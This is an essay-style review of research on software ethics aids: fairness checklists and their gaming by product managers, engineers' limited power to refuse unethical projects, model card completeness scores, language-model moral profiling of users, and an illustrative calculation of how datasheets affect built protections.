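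The case against checklists comes partly from aviation. Checklists were already common there in the 1980s, when a series of airliners crashed after crews had misused them. Pilots skipped or combined items they considered redundant, and so missed critical actions. Some of the practitioners expected software teams to behave in much the same way. One recalled colleagues who wrongly believed that completing a security checklist made their product secure. Another said that product managers have an incentive to look as if they have done the right thing.

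The practitioners asked for several conditions that would make this less likely:

- leaders who treat fairness as a priority, as they had done with security and accessibility
- items that fall at moments when the team already pauses
- freedom for each team to adapt the list to its product
- examples and templates, especially for documenting data
- a link to the measures by which the company judges its teams

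The last condition could undermine the others. One practitioner imagined a vice-president reviewing green, yellow and red fairness ratings every quarter. Such reviews would get executives' attention, but they would also give every product manager a reason to report a green rating.

Madaio and colleagues tried to prevent gaming by leaving out fixed thresholds. They ask teams to "scrutinize" a plan for possible harms, or to define their own fairness criteria. This encourages discussion but weakens the red button, because a developer can hardly stop a release over an item that any conversation would satisfy. For the invented dashboard, an item such as "a colleague has spent an hour trying to find one named person's commits, and failed" would be much harder to satisfy without protecting anybody. A useful list probably needs a few items like this that a product can fail, along with the open questions.

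Practitioners thought that consulting the people affected and monitoring fairness after launch were among the hardest items to carry out. Data subjects therefore stand to lose the most if a team completes only the easy items on the list.

The researchers did not test whether the checklist changed any team's decisions, but said that pilot studies would follow. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues later examined how practitioners adapt the checklist to their own products, since general-purpose aids can be not specific enough to use.

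### Who can refuse

According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at Volkswagen noticed the problem with the emissions software and objected to management, but they did not go to the authorities.

In a 2024 survey by researchers in Oslo, over half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Some may have felt this regret only after the project launched, so the figure does not show how many could have objected in time.

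For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked engineers about their own concerns instead of starting with a principle such as fairness. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 across five continents, including some at non-profits and at firms outside the technology industry. The concerns included military uses of software, which a question about fairness might not have brought up. The researchers see the engineers' problem as a lack of power more than a lack of awareness.

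*Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes a designer, called Francine, who did everything that ethics tools encourage. She learned that a client seeking help with her company's software was involved in harming migrant families at a border. She and a colleague drafted a letter of objection, and she felt that her immediate manager supported them. A chief officer told them, in effect, to do their jobs, because otherwise anyone might stop work over personal values. The company then hired an outside contractor to help the client.

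Francine's refusal spared her from doing the work but didn't change the outcome for the families. Wong therefore argues that researchers should put less effort into tools for individuals and more into what he calls infrastructure, such as a company's review procedures, communities of employees who raise ethical concerns, and the law. A privacy review, for example, could be open to participation and leave a record that others can audit. His diagnosis is persuasive, but one story cannot show that a different procedure would have stopped the contract, since the officer who overruled Francine might have overruled a review board too.

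Refusal seems to work better when the company cannot easily get around it. The accessibility checks were hard to avoid because they applied to the product, whoever was working on it. Control over data can also make a refusal hard to get around. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. One said that access to a customer's data was sometimes "the gatekeeper" for continuing a project. Another said that data holders would not collaborate if they did not trust the interviewee, whether or not their worries were justified.

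Such a data holder has a veto that Francine lacked. But the holder is often an organisation whose interests may differ from those of the people in the records. A company that owns its employees' commit logs, for example, can simply give its developers access.

The CSIRO interviews also show which principles developers think about. Each interviewee picked the three or four that seemed most relevant and could then discuss others. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, privacy and security in 17, and fairness in 10. Contestability, or people's ability to challenge a system's output, came up in 8, and human-centred values, which include autonomy, in only 3. These counts may partly reflect the agency's work on subjects such as agriculture and the environment, where a system may have no data subjects. Twelve of the 21 interviewees were also team or group leaders, who have more say over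 a project than most programmers.

Some interviewees avoided privacy problems by choosing data that did not raise any. One said that genomics researchers split the data between machines, so that no machine holds a whole genome, "[n]ot because it's safer, but because it's more efficient". This protected privacy without anyone having to argue for it. Where privacy made a model less accurate, the interviewees described a constant trade-off, and one had to persuade clients that the extra work was necessary.

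Members of a team also differ in their power to object. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reports a survey of 217 software practitioners in which women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical concerns more often than others. They also felt more able to address them, which is surprising if these groups have less power at work. Practitioners in general often lacked support. Because the survey relies on self-reports, it cannot show whose objections changed a product. It does suggest that two teams using the same checklist could notice different concerns because their members differ.

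Even companies that welcome fairness work may not assign it to anyone. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners go beyond their job descriptions to explain fairness to colleagues in other roles and agree on what an evaluation should achieve. Boyd recommends including ethical work in job descriptions and rewarding it in reviews and promotions. That would at least protect time for the work, although an employee like Francine would still need someone with authority to agree with her.

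### Scoring model cards and predicting moral choices

A model card documents a trained model, as a datasheet documents data. It sets out the model's intended uses, performance and limits, but developers often leave parts of it blank. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, studied the documentation of 240 popular projects on GitHub, Hugging Face and Kaggle, three sites where developers share code, models and data. They describe current documentation as focused on performance, with little on risk and accountability. Drawing on value sensitive design, they sorted 217 pieces of information into eight modules and added a score for how complete a card is.

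The score could help a team see what is missing, but Yang and colleagues derive their priorities and baselines partly from how often existing projects report each item. If hardly any project explains how a person can challenge the model's output, that item may get a low priority because developers neglect it. The score also measures only the card, so a bank that thoroughly documents an unfair lending model could get a high score.

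Other researchers use language models earlier in a project, to find out what people value. Some have had models write ethical user stories or argue for ethical requirements. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, start instead from how people behave. They argue that people find many of their values hard to state but show them more clearly in their decisions. So participants played a role-playing game as themselves, facing moral choices in a realistic setting. GPT-4o, now an old model, then used the records of the game to write a moral profile of each player.

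To test the profiles, the researchers gave the players and the language model new dilemmas and compared their answers to see how well the model predicted each player's choices. The model did better when its instructions led it to connect a player's actions with motives and expertise. This comparison is a sensible check on whether a profile describes the player, but the study did not test whether developers who read the profiles would design anything differently.

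The profiles also create a privacy problem. A company that used this method to learn what its employees thought of a monitoring dashboard would have a description of each employee's moral character, which is more sensitive than a count of their commits. It could reduce the risk by giving developers only a summary of the group.

### From noticing to better software

None of these researchers examined a finished product to see whether an aid had improved it. Boyd's experiment comes closest to showing that an aid changes developers' thinking, but it stopped at the planning stage. Evidence was also missing for software toolkits that measure and reduce bias. In *Towards Ethical Data-Driven Software*, Johnson and Smith reviewed the toolkits then available and found that nobody had tested whether any of them gave developers the promised help in practice.

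A rough calculation shows how much can go wrong between noticing a problem and solving it. Take Boyd's rates of 33 and 64 per cent for raising an issue unprompted. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the issues raised lead to a requirement, that developers build half of those requirements, and that half of the resulting features protect anyone. Then the share of projects that end up with a working protection is

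without a datasheet: 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 4 per cent

with a datasheet: 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 8 per cent.

The datasheet nearly doubles the success rate, but more than nine in ten projects still fail. A company could achieve the same improvement without datasheets by refusing to release a product until its developers had built every protection they had agreed on, which would raise the third figure from 0.5 to 1. With both measures, about 16 per cent of projects would succeed. Tools that help developers notice problems are therefore more useful in companies that act on those problems.

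The calculation treats the later steps as unchanged, so it may overstate how much the datasheet helps. Developers who notice a problem only because they read about it in a document may care less about solving it. Others may assume, as one of Boyd's participants briefly did, that somebody has already dealt with it.

Researchers could test this by giving many teams the same brief for a team dashboard, and giving half of them a datasheet about the commit records as well. Outsiders would then try to extract one programmer's activity from each finished dashboard. The study would be expensive, because it would need about 40 teams in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Boyd found. A smaller study could still be useful if the researchers asked the developers of each dashboard that revealed the programmer's activity whether they had missed the problem,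 postponed the protection or believed that the protection worked.
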